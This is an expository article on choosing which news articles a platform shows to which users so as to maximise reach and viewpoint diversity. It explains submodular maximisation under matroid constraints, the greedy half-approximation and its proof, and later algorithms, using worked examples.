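# Allocating content to users by submodular maximisation under a matroid constraint: what the greedy guarantee secures for reach and viewpoint diversity, and where it fails

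## What is being allocated, and to whom?

News sites, search engines and social networks use software called recommender systems to choose which articles, posts or videos each person sees, usually based on what that person and similar people have picked before. Some computer scientists treat part of this work as an allocation problem. A platform has a stock of articles on a disputed issue, and its users share articles with one another, but the platform itself can place only a few. It must decide which articles to show to which users so that many people see a wide range of views. Aslay, Matakos and colleagues (2018) formulate this problem mathematically in *Maximizing the diversity of exposure in a social network*. They score every possible allocation with one number and prove that a simple step-by-step procedure reaches at least half of the highest possible score.

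Most recommenders pursue a different aim. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2018) describes the standard design as a hybrid of several methods. One finds items like those the user has read, another finds items that similar users have read, and a third might supply the newest items. The system shows a mixture, records which item the user picks, and adjusts the mixture for the next page. This can produce some variety, but companies typically want variety to hold the user's interest, and a spread of political opinion is at best a by-product.

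### Reach and exposure diversity

An article's reach is the expected number of users who see it, whether because the platform showed it to them or because somebody shared it. ("Expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions.) Exposure diversity is the variety of viewpoints a user actually sees, as opposed to the variety available.

The second term comes from media policy, where debates about diversity long concentrated on supply, meaning who owns the outlets and what they offer. Napoli (1997), in *Rethinking Program Diversity Assessment*, pointed out that the regulation of electronic media also assumed an audience that used the variety on offer, which the usual assessments had largely left out. He applied his own measure to 1995 ratings data for prime-time television. In *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, Napoli (1999) divided the idea into diversity of sources, of content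 and of exposure. Helberger and colleagues credit the media scholar Denis McQuail with the underlying distinction, made in 1992, between what an audience selects and what it could have selected. *Exposure Diversity Reconsidered* (Napoli, 2011) argued that there were by then so many outlets that counting them mattered less than understanding what people consumed.

Subscribing to a news outlet on a platform does not guarantee that a user will see its posts. *Ideological discrepancy between Facebook pages and shared news* (2026) cites a field experiment that randomised Facebook users' subscriptions to news outlets. Facebook's ranking supplied fewer posts from outlets on the opposing side, even to people who had subscribed to them. Across the platform, though, users' own choices limited what they saw from the other side more than the ranking did.

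Aslay and colleagues use a less demanding definition of exposure than McQuail's. In their model, a user is exposed to an article once it arrives from the platform or a contact, and the model has no separate step for opening or reading it.

People also disagree about what exposure diversity is for. Helberger and colleagues set out three democratic reasons to want it, each with its own test. On a liberal view, it widens individual choice, so the right amount varies from person to person and user satisfaction is a fair test. On a deliberative view, it helps citizens understand their opponents and compromise, so contact between opposing positions matters most. On an adversarial view, it should unsettle established opinion, and the test is whether minority voices become visible. A score that places everybody on one line between two poles fits the deliberative reason best. It does not adjust for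 readers who want little variety, and it cannot represent voices that lie off the line.

### Why the two goals conflict

People mostly share what they agree with. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) matched a survey of 1,308 American Twitter users with the news links those users had posted, and compared links to mainstream outlets on the user's own side with links to those on the other side. For users with the most like-minded followers, its statistical model predicts about 48 links to their own side's outlets and one to the other side's. For users who believed that their followers were overwhelmingly opponents, it predicts about 8 and 11, which is no clear difference. More than three quarters of the sample had shared no links to any of the political news sites on the study's list.

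These are correlations, and people may choose their networks to suit their habits, so Marie and Petersen also ran experiments. In one, 1,735 participants imagined posting in a Facebook group of either Democrats or Republicans. They preferred to share news that suited their own side, especially with a friendly group. A hostile group made them less willing to share their own side's news, but generally no more willing to share the other side's. Whether an article is shared therefore depends on the leanings of the article, the sharer and the audience together.

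Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing*, analysed 543 million retweets and quote tweets from around the 2020 US presidential election. They treat a retweet as a public sign of agreement that also widens a message's reach. Quote tweets that openly opposed the original were a very small share of the records. Because the study infers users' leanings from the outlets they retweet, its data cannot show independently how often people forward views they reject. Right-leaning users engaged more with material from the other side than left-leaning users did, so a rule under which sharing falls off equally in both directions is a simplification.

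The platform therefore faces a trade-off between reach and variety. An article that matches a user's leaning will spread but adds little variety for anyone who sees it, while one that sharply opposes her leaning adds a lot of variety for her but tends not to spread beyond her.

### The model, piece by piece

On a single disputed issue, such as a carbon tax, every user and every article has a leaning, a number from −1 (strongly in favour) to +1 (strongly against). A user can see what the people she follows share.

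Articles spread by a process called *independent cascade*. Each user who receives an article gets one chance to pass it to each follower, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability. Followers who receive it then get the same single chance with their own followers, and the process stops when no attempts are left. Suppose one user passes an article to a second with probability 0.8, and the second passes it to a third with probability 0.8. If the platform shows an article to the first user, the third sees it with probability 0.64, and the article's reach is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44. The chance that a user passes on an article does not depend on what else she has seen.

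The sharing probability can differ for each article and each pair of sharer and follower. In most of their trials, Aslay and colleagues made it fall with *d*, the larger of the distances from the article's leaning to the sharer's and to the follower's. In one version, they set it at 0.25 × (1 − *d*/2). In a 2021 revision under the same title, Matakos, Aslay and colleagues explicitly assume that users' leanings are stable and the sharing probabilities fixed, and they treat estimating either as a separate task.

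An allocation is a set of user–article pairs, where each pair represents placing one article before one user. The model uses pairs because the same article can have very different effects depending on who receives it. One cap limits how many articles the platform may place before each user, because users have limited attention. A second cap limits the total number of placements across all users, because each one interrupts posts from people the user chose to follow. Neither cap covers articles that reach users through sharing.

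In the 2018 paper, each user's range score is the distance between the two most extreme leanings among her own and those of the articles she sees. It runs from 0 to 2. A user scores 0 if she sees no articles, or only articles that exactly match her own leaning. The score of an allocation is the expected sum of all users' scores, averaged over the random outcomes of sharing. The 2021 revision uses a different measure of diversity.

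### Ana and her followers

Ana's viewpoint is −0.5. Her followers are all at +0.5 and have no followers of their own. The platform can show her an article at 0, which she passes to each follower with probability 0.8, or one at +1, which she passes to each with probability 0.1.

The article at 0 gives Ana a range of 0.5. A follower who receives it also has a range of 0.5, and since this happens with probability 0.8, each follower adds 0.4 on average. The article at +1 gives Ana a range of 1.5. A follower who receives it also has a range of 0.5, but this happens with probability 0.1, so each follower adds only 0.05 on average.

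With one follower, the article at +1 is the better choice, by 1.55 to 0.9. The article at 0 is better from the third follower on, and with ten followers it leads by 4.5 to 2.0. On Twitter a share would go to all ten followers or to none, but the averages here would be the same.

The result is sensitive to the sharing probabilities. Under the formula with 0.25 above, Ana would pass on the article at 0 with probability 0.1875 and the one at +1 with probability 0.0625. The two articles would tie at sixteen followers, and the article at 0 would do better only with more than sixteen. A platform that guessed the probabilities wrongly could easily pick the wrong article, even if it knew every leaning exactly.

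Now suppose the platform may show Ana both articles. Her own range stays at 1.5, because 0 already lies between −0.5 and +1. Each follower adds 0.45 on average, because the article at 0 extends his range downwards and the article at +1 extends it upwards.

| Articles placed before Ana | Score with one follower | Score with ten followers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| The article at 0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
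| The article at +1 | 1.55 | 2.0 |
| Both | 1.95 | 6.0 |

### The terms that the theory needs

A *set function* is a rule that gives a number to every set. Each column of the table is a set function, because it gives a score to every set of articles the platform could show Ana.

The *marginal gain* of a pair is how much the score rises when the platform adds that pair to an allocation. With one follower, the pair of Ana and the article at 0 has a marginal gain of 0.9 when the allocation is empty.

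A set function is *monotone* if adding a pair never lowers its value. The range score is monotone because showing a user another article cannot narrow the span of leanings they see.

It is *submodular* if the marginal gain of a pair never grows as the allocation grows, which economists know as diminishing returns. With one follower, the article at 0 adds 0.9 by itself but only 0.4 once the article at +1 is in place. In symbols, for any allocation *S*, any larger allocation *T* that contains all of *S*, and any pair *e* outside *T*:

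*f*(*S* with *e*) − *f*(*S*) ≥ *f*(*T* with *e*) − *f*(*T*)

Reach behaves the same way. If two users have the same followers, showing an article to the second user adds less reach once the first has it.

A score is *additive* across a set of parts if it equals the sum of what each part contributes on its own. The total is additive across users, since it is the sum of their ranges. Ana's own range is not additive across articles, because the two articles give her 0.5 and 1.5 separately but 1.5 together, not 2.

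The allocations that the two caps permit form a *matroid*. This means that every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, and that a smaller permitted set can always be extended by adding some element of a larger one. For example, if the caps permit one allocation of two pairs and another of three, at least one of the three pairs can be added to the two without breaking a cap.

Aslay and colleagues use the *greedy rule*, which repeatedly adds the permitted user-article pair with the largest marginal gain. Suppose Ana has ten followers, and the platform can make two placements in total, with at most one article per user. The rule first shows Ana the article at 0, for a score of 4.5. Its best remaining move is to show the article at +1 directly to one of her followers, which raises the score to 5.0. Without the per-user cap, it would have shown Ana both articles and reached 6.0.

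In a case this small, the platform could try every allocation. With 100 users and 10 articles there are 1,000 pairs, and about 8 trillion ways to choose five of them, before the cap per user rules some out. The number of ways to choose ten has 24 digits. Finding the best allocation is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They aim for a good *approximation ratio*, the share of the best possible score that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach on every input. If the ratio is one half and the best allocation scores 6, the algorithm always returns an allocation that scores at least 3.

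### Where the model came from

The problem began in marketing, when Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson asked which customers a firm should win over first, perhaps with free samples, to set off the largest chain of recommendations. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, formulated this as *influence maximisation*, the task of choosing a fixed number of people so that the expected number of people the product reaches is as large as possible. One of their two main models of spread was the independent cascade, which Goldenberg, Libai and Muller had recently studied for word-of-mouth advertising. Kempe and colleagues showed that finding the best group is NP-hard, and that the greedy rule achieves at least about 63% of that group's expected reach.

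Aslay and colleagues added leanings, several articles at once and the cap per user to influence maximisation, which remains a special case of their problem. If every user has a leaning of 0 and the only article has a leaning of +1, everyone who sees it has a range of exactly 1, so an allocation's score is the article's reach. A method that always found the best allocation would therefore also solve influence maximisation, which is how they show that their problem is NP-hard.

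A second paper from 2018, *Tell me something my friends do not know*, addresses a slightly different problem. It defines a filter bubble as a lack of diversity among connected people, and asks which few users should change their news diet so that neighbours in the network differ as much as possible. *Balancing spreads of influence in a social network* (2019) compares the two versions and notes that this one is inapproximable, which means that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best score unless every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a fast solution. The method in the 2018 paper comes with no guarantee.

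## What does the greedy guarantee promise, and why does it hold?

Aslay and colleagues use a guarantee that Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978. If the score is monotone, submodular and never negative, and the permitted sets form a matroid, the greedy rule always achieves at least half of the highest score of any permitted set.

The theorem applies to sets in general, not only to sets of user–article pairs. Goundan and Schulz (2007), in *Revisiting the Greedy Approach to Submodular Set Function Maximization*, show that problems in search advertising, combinatorial auctions and wireless sensor networks have the same form. Several algorithms that other researchers had published for these problems were versions of a greedy method from 1978.

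### Why the two caps form a matroid

Removing placements never breaks a cap, so every subset of a permitted allocation is also permitted. A smaller permitted allocation can also always be extended with some pair from a larger one without breaking a cap. This is called the *exchange property*, and it is harder to prove.

If *A* and *B* are permitted allocations and *B* has more pairs, at least one user must have more articles in *B* than in *A*. *B* must therefore give her some article that *A* does not. Adding that pair to *A* breaks neither her cap nor the cap on the total, because both counts are still at most what they are in *B*, which respects both caps.

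With only the cap per user, this structure is a *partition matroid*, because each user's pairs form a separate group with its own limit. Adding the total cap makes it a *truncated* partition matroid. Goundan and Schulz describe a wider class, *laminar* matroids, which allow limits on any groups as long as every two groups are either nested or don't overlap. A platform could therefore also cap placements per region if each user belongs to only one region.

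Caps per user form a matroid, and so do caps per article, but the allocations that satisfy both need not form one. Suppose each user may receive one article and each article may go to one user. One permitted allocation gives article *x* to Ana and *y* to Ben. A smaller one gives only *y* to Ana. Neither pair from the larger allocation can be added to the smaller one, because Ana already has an article and *y* is already assigned.

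Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey also showed that if a set must satisfy *p* matroids at once, the greedy rule guarantees 1/(*p* + 1) of the optimum, which is one third for two matroids. Roughly, each greedy choice can block one good pair through each matroid, so the possible loss grows with the number of matroids.

### A case where the rule gets barely half

Suppose a platform can show articles only to Ana and Ben, who have one slot each, and the score is the number of people who see at least one article. Showing article *x* to Ana reaches 101 people, including her and Ben. Showing it to Ben reaches 100 of those people, again including both of them. Showing article *y* to Ana reaches her and 99 people who are not among those 101. Showing *y* to Ben reaches only him, because he has nobody to pass it on to.

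The greedy rule gives *x* to Ana, because 101 is the largest gain available. Her slot is now full, and nothing it can give Ben reaches anyone new, so the final score is 101. Giving *y* to Ana and *x* to Ben would have reached 199 people, so the rule gets 50.8% of the optimum. Larger numbers bring the ratio closer to half. If the three figures are 1,001, 1,000 and 999, it is 50.1%.

The rule uses Ana's slot for something Ben could have done almost as well, even though only Ana could spread *y*. It makes this choice because it immediately reached one more person than the alternatives, and it cannot undo the choice later.

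This can also happen with the range score. If everyone has a leaning of 0 and both articles have a leaning of +1, the score equals the number of people reached, and the model allows two such articles to spread differently.

Goundan and Schulz give an abstract example of the same problem. Two first choices are tied, and if the greedy rule picks the wrong one, it can end with exactly half the optimal value. The rule's guarantee of one half therefore can't be improved for matroids in general.

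### The proof

The proof compares the greedy allocation *S* with the best permitted allocation *O*, pair by pair. *Submodular functions*, a set of lecture notes by Faenza (2021), gives the proof for any matroid. For the two caps, it needs only counting.

We can assume that *S* and *O* have the same number of pairs. *S* is full because the greedy rule stops only when no more pairs fit. We can assume *O* is full too, because adding pairs never lowers its score. By the exchange property, any two full allocations have the same size, since otherwise the smaller one would have room for a pair from the larger.

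The next step is to match every pair in *O* with a pair in *S*, so that swapping one for the other in *S* never breaks a cap:

- Match any pair that is in both allocations with itself.
- For each user, match her remaining placements in *S* with her remaining placements in *O*, as far as they go. A swap between them leaves her count unchanged.
- Match whatever is left over in any order. A leftover pair from *O* belongs to a user who has fewer placements in *S* than in *O*, so she has room for it, and the swap leaves the total unchanged.

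Let *e*₁, *e*₂, … be the greedy pairs in the order the rule added them, and let *o*₁, *o*₂, … be their partners in *O*. Let *S*ᵢ₋₁ be the greedy allocation just before step *i*. Because *o*ᵢ could replace *e*ᵢ in the finished allocation, it could also join the smaller allocation *S*ᵢ₋₁. The rule could therefore have added *o*ᵢ at step *i*, and it chose *e*ᵢ because the gain from *e*ᵢ was at least as large.

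The quantity in each row of the table is at least as large as the one above it. The last column gives the numbers for Ana and Ben, where *o*₁ is the pair of Ana and *y*, and *o*₂ is the pair of Ben and *x*.

| Quantity | Why it is at least as large as the row above | Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| *f*(*O*) | | 199 |
| *f*(*O* and *S* together) | Monotone: adding pairs to *O* cannot lower the score | 200 |
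| *f*(*S*) + what each *o*ᵢ would add to *S* | Submodular: adding the pairs one after another gains no more than adding each to *S* separately | 101 + 99 + 0 = 200 |
| *f*(*S*) + what each *o*ᵢ would have added to *S*ᵢ₋₁ | Submodular: a pair adds at least as much to the smaller, earlier allocation | 101 + 100 + 0 = 201 |
| *f*(*S*) + what each *e*ᵢ did add to *S*ᵢ₋₁ | Matroid and greedy rule: *o*ᵢ was available at step *i*, and *e*ᵢ had the largest gain | 101 + 101 + 0 = 202 |

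The gains of the greedy pairs add up to *f*(*S*) − *f*(∅), where ∅ is the empty allocation. The last row therefore equals 2*f*(*S*) − *f*(∅). Since *f*(∅) is not negative, the optimum is at most twice the greedy score.

In the second row, *O* and *S* together may exceed the caps, as in the example, where Ana would have two articles. The proof still holds because the score is defined for every set of pairs and the combined set is used only as a bound.

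Two variations follow from small changes to the last row. If a platform can only find a pair whose gain is at least some share of the largest, the guarantee weakens gradually. Goundan and Schulz's general result implies that always getting at least 80% of the largest available gain still reaches 44% of the optimum. They also cover a rule that goes through the users in any order, filling each user's slots with the best articles for her before moving on. This rule has the same guarantee of one half, so a platform could serve people in the order they log in. But the guarantee holds only when all the caps are per user. If there were also a cap on the total, the first few users could use it up and leave nothing for someone with far more followers.

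### What the half is half of

Some scores are high before the platform does anything. Suppose a score also counts what people see from the accounts they follow, which is worth 900, and the best allocation would raise it to 1,000. A guarantee of half of 1,000 is then empty, since a platform that places nothing already has 900. Subtracting *f*(∅) from both sides of the final inequality gives a more useful version:

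*f*(*S*) − *f*(∅) ≥ ½ × (*f*(*O*) − *f*(∅))

The greedy rule gets at least half of the best possible *gain over showing nothing*. In this case, its score must be at least 950. Aslay and colleagues' score is 0 when the platform shows nothing, so for them this is the same as getting at least half of the best possible score.

The guarantee applies only to the total, not to any particular user. In the example above, the 99 people whom only *y* can reach see no article, although the optimum would have reached them all. The optimum can also leave people out, if reaching them would use placements that add more elsewhere.

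The optimum is also limited by the platform's stock of articles and the caps. When Ana had ten followers and the platform could make two placements, with at most one per user, the greedy rule scored 5.0, which was the best permitted score. But a user's range can be as high as 2, so eleven people could in principle score 22, and the optimum is only 23% of that. If the platform's whole stock is bland, the greedy rule can reach the optimum and still leave everyone's news nearly as narrow as before.

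The guarantee of half the best possible score also applies only to the score being maximised. A platform might instead care about how many users have a range above 1. An allocation that gives many users a small range can have a fairly high total even if no user has a range above 1.

One half is a floor for every possible input, but the proof also gives a way to calculate a better figure for a particular one. By the third row of the table, the optimum is at most *f*(*S*) plus what the pairs in *O* would each add to *S*. *O* is unknown, but the platform can easily find the permitted set for which these separate additions are largest, and their total plus *f*(*S*) is an upper limit on the optimum. With Ana and her ten followers, the limit is 6.95, which is the 5.0 already achieved plus 1.45 for showing Ana the article at +1 and 0.5 for showing it to a second follower. The platform therefore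 knows that it has at least 72% of the optimum without having to find it. For Ana and Ben, the same calculation gives a limit of 200 and a share of 50.5%, which correctly indicates that there may be a much better allocation.

### Getting from 50% to 63%

When there is a cap on the total but none per user, the same greedy rule has a stronger guarantee. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that it reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the optimum. Kempe and colleagues applied this result to get their guarantee for influence maximisation.

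Faenza's notes give the proof. Suppose the cap is *k* placements. At every step, all the pairs in the optimal allocation are still available, and adding them all would close the gap between the current score and the optimum. There are at most *k* pairs, so by submodularity at least one closes at least 1/*k* of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *k* steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of its original size, which is always less than 1/*e*, or about 37%. The guarantee is 75% of the optimum for two placements and 65% for ten, and it falls towards 63% as the number grows.

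Per-user caps break this argument, because an early choice can use up a slot that the optimal allocation uses for something else. The matching in the previous proof only ensures that each optimal pair was available at one particular step. If Ana could take two articles in the example, the rule would give her *y* as well and reach 200.

For about thirty years, nobody knew whether any fast method could guarantee 63% under every matroid. Chekuri, Calinescu and Vondrák (2007), in *Maximizing a Submodular Set Function subject to a Matroid Constraint*, achieved it for a class of scores that includes the number of people reached. With Pál, they then extended it to all monotone submodular scores. Their method, the *continuous greedy* algorithm, avoids committing to whole placements until the end. It gives each pair a probability, which starts at zero, and works in many small steps:

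1. Imagine including each pair at random with its current probability, and estimate by sampling how much each pair would add on average.
2. Find the permitted allocation for which these average gains have the largest sum. This is easy, because the sum is additive across pairs, and for additive scores under a matroid the ordinary greedy rule finds the exact optimum.
3. Raise the probability of every pair in that allocation by a small amount.
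4. When the probabilities correspond to one full allocation, convert them into actual placements by a rounding procedure that loses nothing.

In the example, the algorithm begins by raising the probability that Ana gets *x* and that Ben gets *x*. These two assignments reach almost the same people, so the value of giving *x* to Ana falls as Ben becomes more likely to have it. After about a hundredth of the run, *y* becomes the better use of Ana's slot, and the remaining steps raise her probability of getting *y* instead. Rounding then gives the optimal allocation, which reaches 199 people.

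*Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search* (Filmus and Ward, 2012) reaches the same ratio using only whole placements. Its algorithm runs the greedy rule, then improves the result by swapping one pair at a time. Ordinary swapping guarantees only half the best possible score, as the example shows. Suppose Ana has *x* and Ben has *y*, for a score of 101. Giving Ben *x* instead leaves the score at 101, and so does giving Ana *y* instead, so no single swap helps, although making both would raise the score to 199.

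Filmus and Ward therefore judge both the greedy choices and the swaps by an auxiliary score, a weighted sum of the real scores of all subsets of the allocation. This score favours allocations that would still be good if some of their pairs were removed. It makes giving Ben *x* worthwhile, as a backup for Ana's copy. Once he has it, replacing Ana's *x* with *y* is a clear improvement, and the search reaches 199.

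No fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a fast solution. Feige proved this for *maximum coverage*, the problem of choosing *k* sets that together contain as many elements as possible. The limit also applies to the exposure problem, because any maximum coverage problem can be written as one. Each set becomes a user who always shares and whose followers represent the set's elements. Everyone has a leaning of 0, and there is one article, with a leaning of +1. Each element is represented by many identical followers, so that the chosen users themselves hardly affect the total.

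Nemhauser and Wolsey had earlier proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that an algorithm that can only evaluate the score on particular sets would need exponentially many evaluations to beat 63%. This limit is less relevant to a platform, which knows its network and can use that knowledge directly. Both limits are for monotone scores. The problem is harder for scores that can fall as the allocation grows, as Feldman and Kuhnle (2026) explain in *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint*.

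The simple greedy rule guarantees half of the best possible score, and a better algorithm for the same problem can guarantee 63%. A platform that switched to the better algorithm might still see no change in its actual score. With Ana's ten followers, for instance, the simple rule was already optimal.

### When pairs overlap only a little

The trouble in the example came from a pair that was worth 100 by itself and nothing after another choice. *Curvature* measures how much of this a score allows. Vondrák (2010), in *Submodularity and Curvature*, defines it as the largest share of its stand-alone value that any pair can lose once other pairs are in place:

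*c* = 1 − the smallest value of (what *e* adds to *S*) / (what *e* adds to nothing)

The minimum is over all pairs *e* and all sets *S* that do not contain *e*. If *c* is 0, no pair ever loses value, so the score is additive and the greedy rule finds the optimum. If *c* is 1, some pair can become worthless. Conforti and Cornuéjols proved in 1984 that the greedy rule guarantees 1/(1 + *c*) of the optimal score under a matroid. Vondrák showed that the continuous greedy algorithm guarantees (1 − *e*^(−*c*))/*c*, where *e* is Euler's number, not a pair. At a curvature of one half, these guarantees are 67% and 79%.

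Suppose the platform can show articles only to Ana, who has ten followers. The article at 0 is worth 4.5 alone and adds 4.0 if Ana already has the article at +1. The article at +1 is worth 2.0 alone and adds 1.5 if she already has the article at 0. The article at +1 loses the larger share of its value, a quarter, so *c* is 0.25 and the greedy guarantee rises to 80%.

This is unlikely to help with the range score on a real platform. Once a user with no followers has seen an article whose leaning differs from hers, a second article with that same leaning adds nothing to the score, so the curvature is 1 and the guarantee returns to one half. One such user among millions is enough, because curvature is defined by the worst pair.

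Vondrák also uses a looser definition, which measures only how much value other pairs would add to one optimal allocation. He proved that, under this definition, no algorithm can beat his ratio with a reasonable number of evaluations of the score. *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature* (2013) distinguishes this result from one for the original definition. But the range score has the same problem under the looser definition if the optimal allocation gives our user one of the two articles.

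### Progress from 2024 to 2026

The methods that reached 63% all relied on random sampling, which also made them slow. Without randomness, the best guarantee remained one half until *Deterministic (1/2 + ε)-Approximation for Submodular Maximization over a Matroid* (2018) raised it slightly, to 50.08%. In *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization*, Buchbinder and Feldman (2024) gave a deterministic algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to 63%.

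Like Filmus and Ward's algorithm, Buchbinder and Feldman's swaps pairs to improve an auxiliary score. It divides the allocation into a fixed number of groups, ℓ, and calculates the auxiliary score as a weighted sum of the real score over every combination of whole groups. With few groups, a computer can calculate this sum exactly instead of estimating it from samples. The basic version guarantees a share of 1 − (1 + 1/ℓ)^(−ℓ). With one group, it is ordinary swapping and guarantees 50%. Two groups raise the guarantee to 56%, and ten raise it to 61%. The number of combinations doubles with every extra group, so ten groups have 1,024. As with the greedy rule, the bound also holds for the gain over showing nothing.

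Other recent work aims for speed, which researchers usually measure by how many times an algorithm scores a set or checks whether a set is permitted. In the exposure problem, scoring takes most of the computation because each score is an average over random outcomes of sharing. *A Poisson Process for Submodular Maximization* (Ganz Rozenman, Kulik and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that starts with any full allocation and makes swaps at random times, less often as it runs. When each user has one slot and there is no total cap, the number of scores it needs grows only in proportion to the number of user–article pairs. It was the first method to get close to 63% at that speed.

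*Nearly-Linear Query Algorithm for Submodular Maximization subject to a Matroid Constraint* (Terao, 2026) gives an algorithm that comes close to that speed for every matroid. The number of queries is proportional to the number of pairs, apart from logarithmic factors, and rises only moderately as the required ratio approaches 63%. This settled a question that Buchbinder and Feldman had left open. Terao notes that earlier work had already achieved a nearly linear number of score evaluations for laminar matroids, the type formed by the two caps in the exposure model.

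All of these algorithms assume that the full list of pairs is available at the start, but news arrives all day. One way to model this is the *submodular secretary problem*, in which candidates arrive in random order and the algorithm must accept or reject each one immediately. *The Submodular Secretary Problem* (2026) proves that the best possible ratio for monotone scores is again 1 − 1/*e*. The AI model GPT-6 Astra wrote a version of all the paper's proofs for the proof checker Lean.

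A platform can usually revise its choices, however, and articles also go out of date. *From Linear to Polylogarithmic* (2026), which uses recommender systems as its main example, allows pairs to appear and disappear at any time. Its algorithm keeps an allocation worth, on average, almost a quarter of the current optimum. The work per change grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of pairs, however many placements the platform makes. (The paper's introduction credits the classic greedy algorithm with 1 − 1/*e* under a matroid, but that is the figure for a plain size limit.)

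Quick updates halve the old guarantee, which is a large loss, and a platform with a small stock of articles might do better to rerun the greedy rule every hour. The guarantee of a quarter of the optimum also requires that changes to the stock be independent of the algorithm's random choices. Publishers who watch what a platform promotes, and then write more of it, would break that assumption.

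## Which measures of diversity meet the theorem's conditions?

The greedy algorithm is guaranteed at least half the best possible score if the score is monotone, submodular and never negative. Researchers measure diversity in many ways, and a small detail in a measure's definition can determine whether it meets these conditions. The easiest way to test a measure is to start with one user who has already seen a fixed set of articles, and add sharing afterwards.

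### The range of leanings

The 2018 range score of Aslay and colleagues measures the width of the range of leanings a user sees, including her own. Suppose this range runs from *m* to *M*. An article with leaning *x* widens it only if *x* lies outside, and the gain is then *x* − *M* or *m* − *x*. Seeing more articles cannot lower *M* or raise *m*, so it cannot increase the gain from *x*. The gain is also never negative, so the score is both monotone and submodular.

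The proof depends on including the user's own leaning in the score. If the score were the range of the articles alone, an article at +1 would add nothing for a user who has seen no articles, because a single article has a range of 0. If she had already seen an article at 0, it would add 1. This score is still monotone, but it is not submodular because the marginal gain has grown.

The greedy rule can then fail completely. Suppose Ana and Ben have one slot each and Cleo follows both. Ana passes on only article *y*, at +1, and Ben passes on only article *x*, at −1. Every first placement scores 0, so the rule has to break a tie. If it gives *x* to Ana, Cleo can no longer see both articles, and the final score is 0. Giving *y* to Ana and *x* to Ben would have scored 2.

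A score that counts only co-exposed users, those who see both sides, fails in the same way. If it also counts users who see neither side, it is not even monotone.

### The gaps between leanings

The range score ignores everything between the two extremes. A user who has seen articles at −1 and +1 scores 2, and twenty more from the middle of the debate add nothing. In their 2021 revision, Aslay and colleagues therefore measure how well the articles fill the spectrum. They mark the leanings of the user and her articles on the line from −1 to +1, always mark the two ends as well, and square the gap between each mark and the next:

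*f* = 1 − ¼ × (sum of the squared gaps)

Suppose a new article at *x* falls between the neighbouring marks *a* and *b*. It splits the gap in two, and

(*b* − *a*)² = (*x* − *a*)² + (*b* − *x*)² + 2(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)

The sum of the squared gaps therefore falls by the last term, and the score rises by a quarter of it:

marginal gain = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/2

Neither factor is ever negative, so the score is monotone. As the user sees more articles, the nearest marks on either side of *x* never move farther from it, so neither factor can grow and the score is submodular. For Ana, at −0.5, an article at 0 is worth 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25. If she has already seen an article at +0.5, the one at 0 is worth 0.125.

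For a given number of marks, even spacing gives the highest score. Suppose a user at −1 can see two articles, and the platform has articles at every leaning. The greedy rule first picks an article at 0, for a gain of 0.5, and then one at −0.5 or +0.5, for a gain of 0.125. The total is 0.625, while the best pair, at −1/3 and +1/3, scores 0.667.

Under this formula, an article at exactly −1 or +1 adds nothing for any user, because the two ends always have marks. A user at −1 gains 0 from an article at +1, the furthest possible from her own view, but 0.5 from an article at 0. The range score would give 2 and 1 respectively. In the example of Ana and her followers, choosing between the articles at 0 and +1 is no longer a trade-off, because the article at +1 scores 0 however many followers she has. There may be good reasons not to show people the most extreme opposing articles, but the formula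 isn't based on them and would give 0 even to a calm, well-argued article at +1.

The marks at the ends also mean that a user can have a positive score before seeing any content. The formula gives a user with leaning *ℓ* a starting score of (1 − *ℓ*²)/2, which is 0.5 for a user at 0. The useful form of the guarantee is therefore the one that bounds the gain over showing nothing.

The published results do not fit this reading of the formula. In the revision's fracking network of about 374,000 Twitter users, the mean squared leaning is 0.61, so the average score should be about 0.195 before any article is shown. But the reported average after 50 placements is 0.001. Either the figures are gains over showing nothing, or users who see no article get a score of 0. The second convention would also satisfy the theorem, because lowering the score of the empty set only increases the gain from each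 user's first article. However, it would give a user with leaning 0 a gain of 0.5 for seeing an article with leaning 0, even though the article matches her existing view.

### Coverage of topics and viewpoints

Coverage scores do without the line between two poles. They sort articles into topics or viewpoints and count how many of these a user encounters. Wang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Stochastic Submodular Maximization with On-Demand User Requests*, apply this to a news site. Each article covers certain topics, and the user clicks on article *i* with probability *p*ᵢ. The score is the expected number of topics on which she clicks at least one article:

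*f* = the sum, over topics, of 1 − (the product of 1 − *p*ᵢ over the articles shown on that topic)

If the user clicks each article with probability 0.5, the first article on a topic adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125. In general, an article adds its own click probability times the chance that the user has not yet clicked anything on that topic. Showing more articles never increases that chance, so the score is monotone and submodular.

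The site can show only a limited number of articles per visit, so the constraint is a partition matroid in which each visit is a group with its own cap. The site can therefore fill each visit greedily, without knowing whether the user will return, and still achieve at least half of what it could have with full foresight. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that must commit to its choices at each visit can guarantee more.

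Unlike the exposure model, this model separates seeing a headline from choosing to read the article. But it assumes that click probabilities are known and fixed, and that a topic stays covered once a reader has clicked on a story about it. If a reader clicked on a story about a carbon tax a year ago, another one adds no value in the model.

Coverage also depends on where the boundaries between viewpoints lie. If the viewpoints are four equal bands of the line from −1 to +1, articles at −0.01 and +0.01 cover two viewpoints, while articles at −0.49 and −0.01 cover only one.

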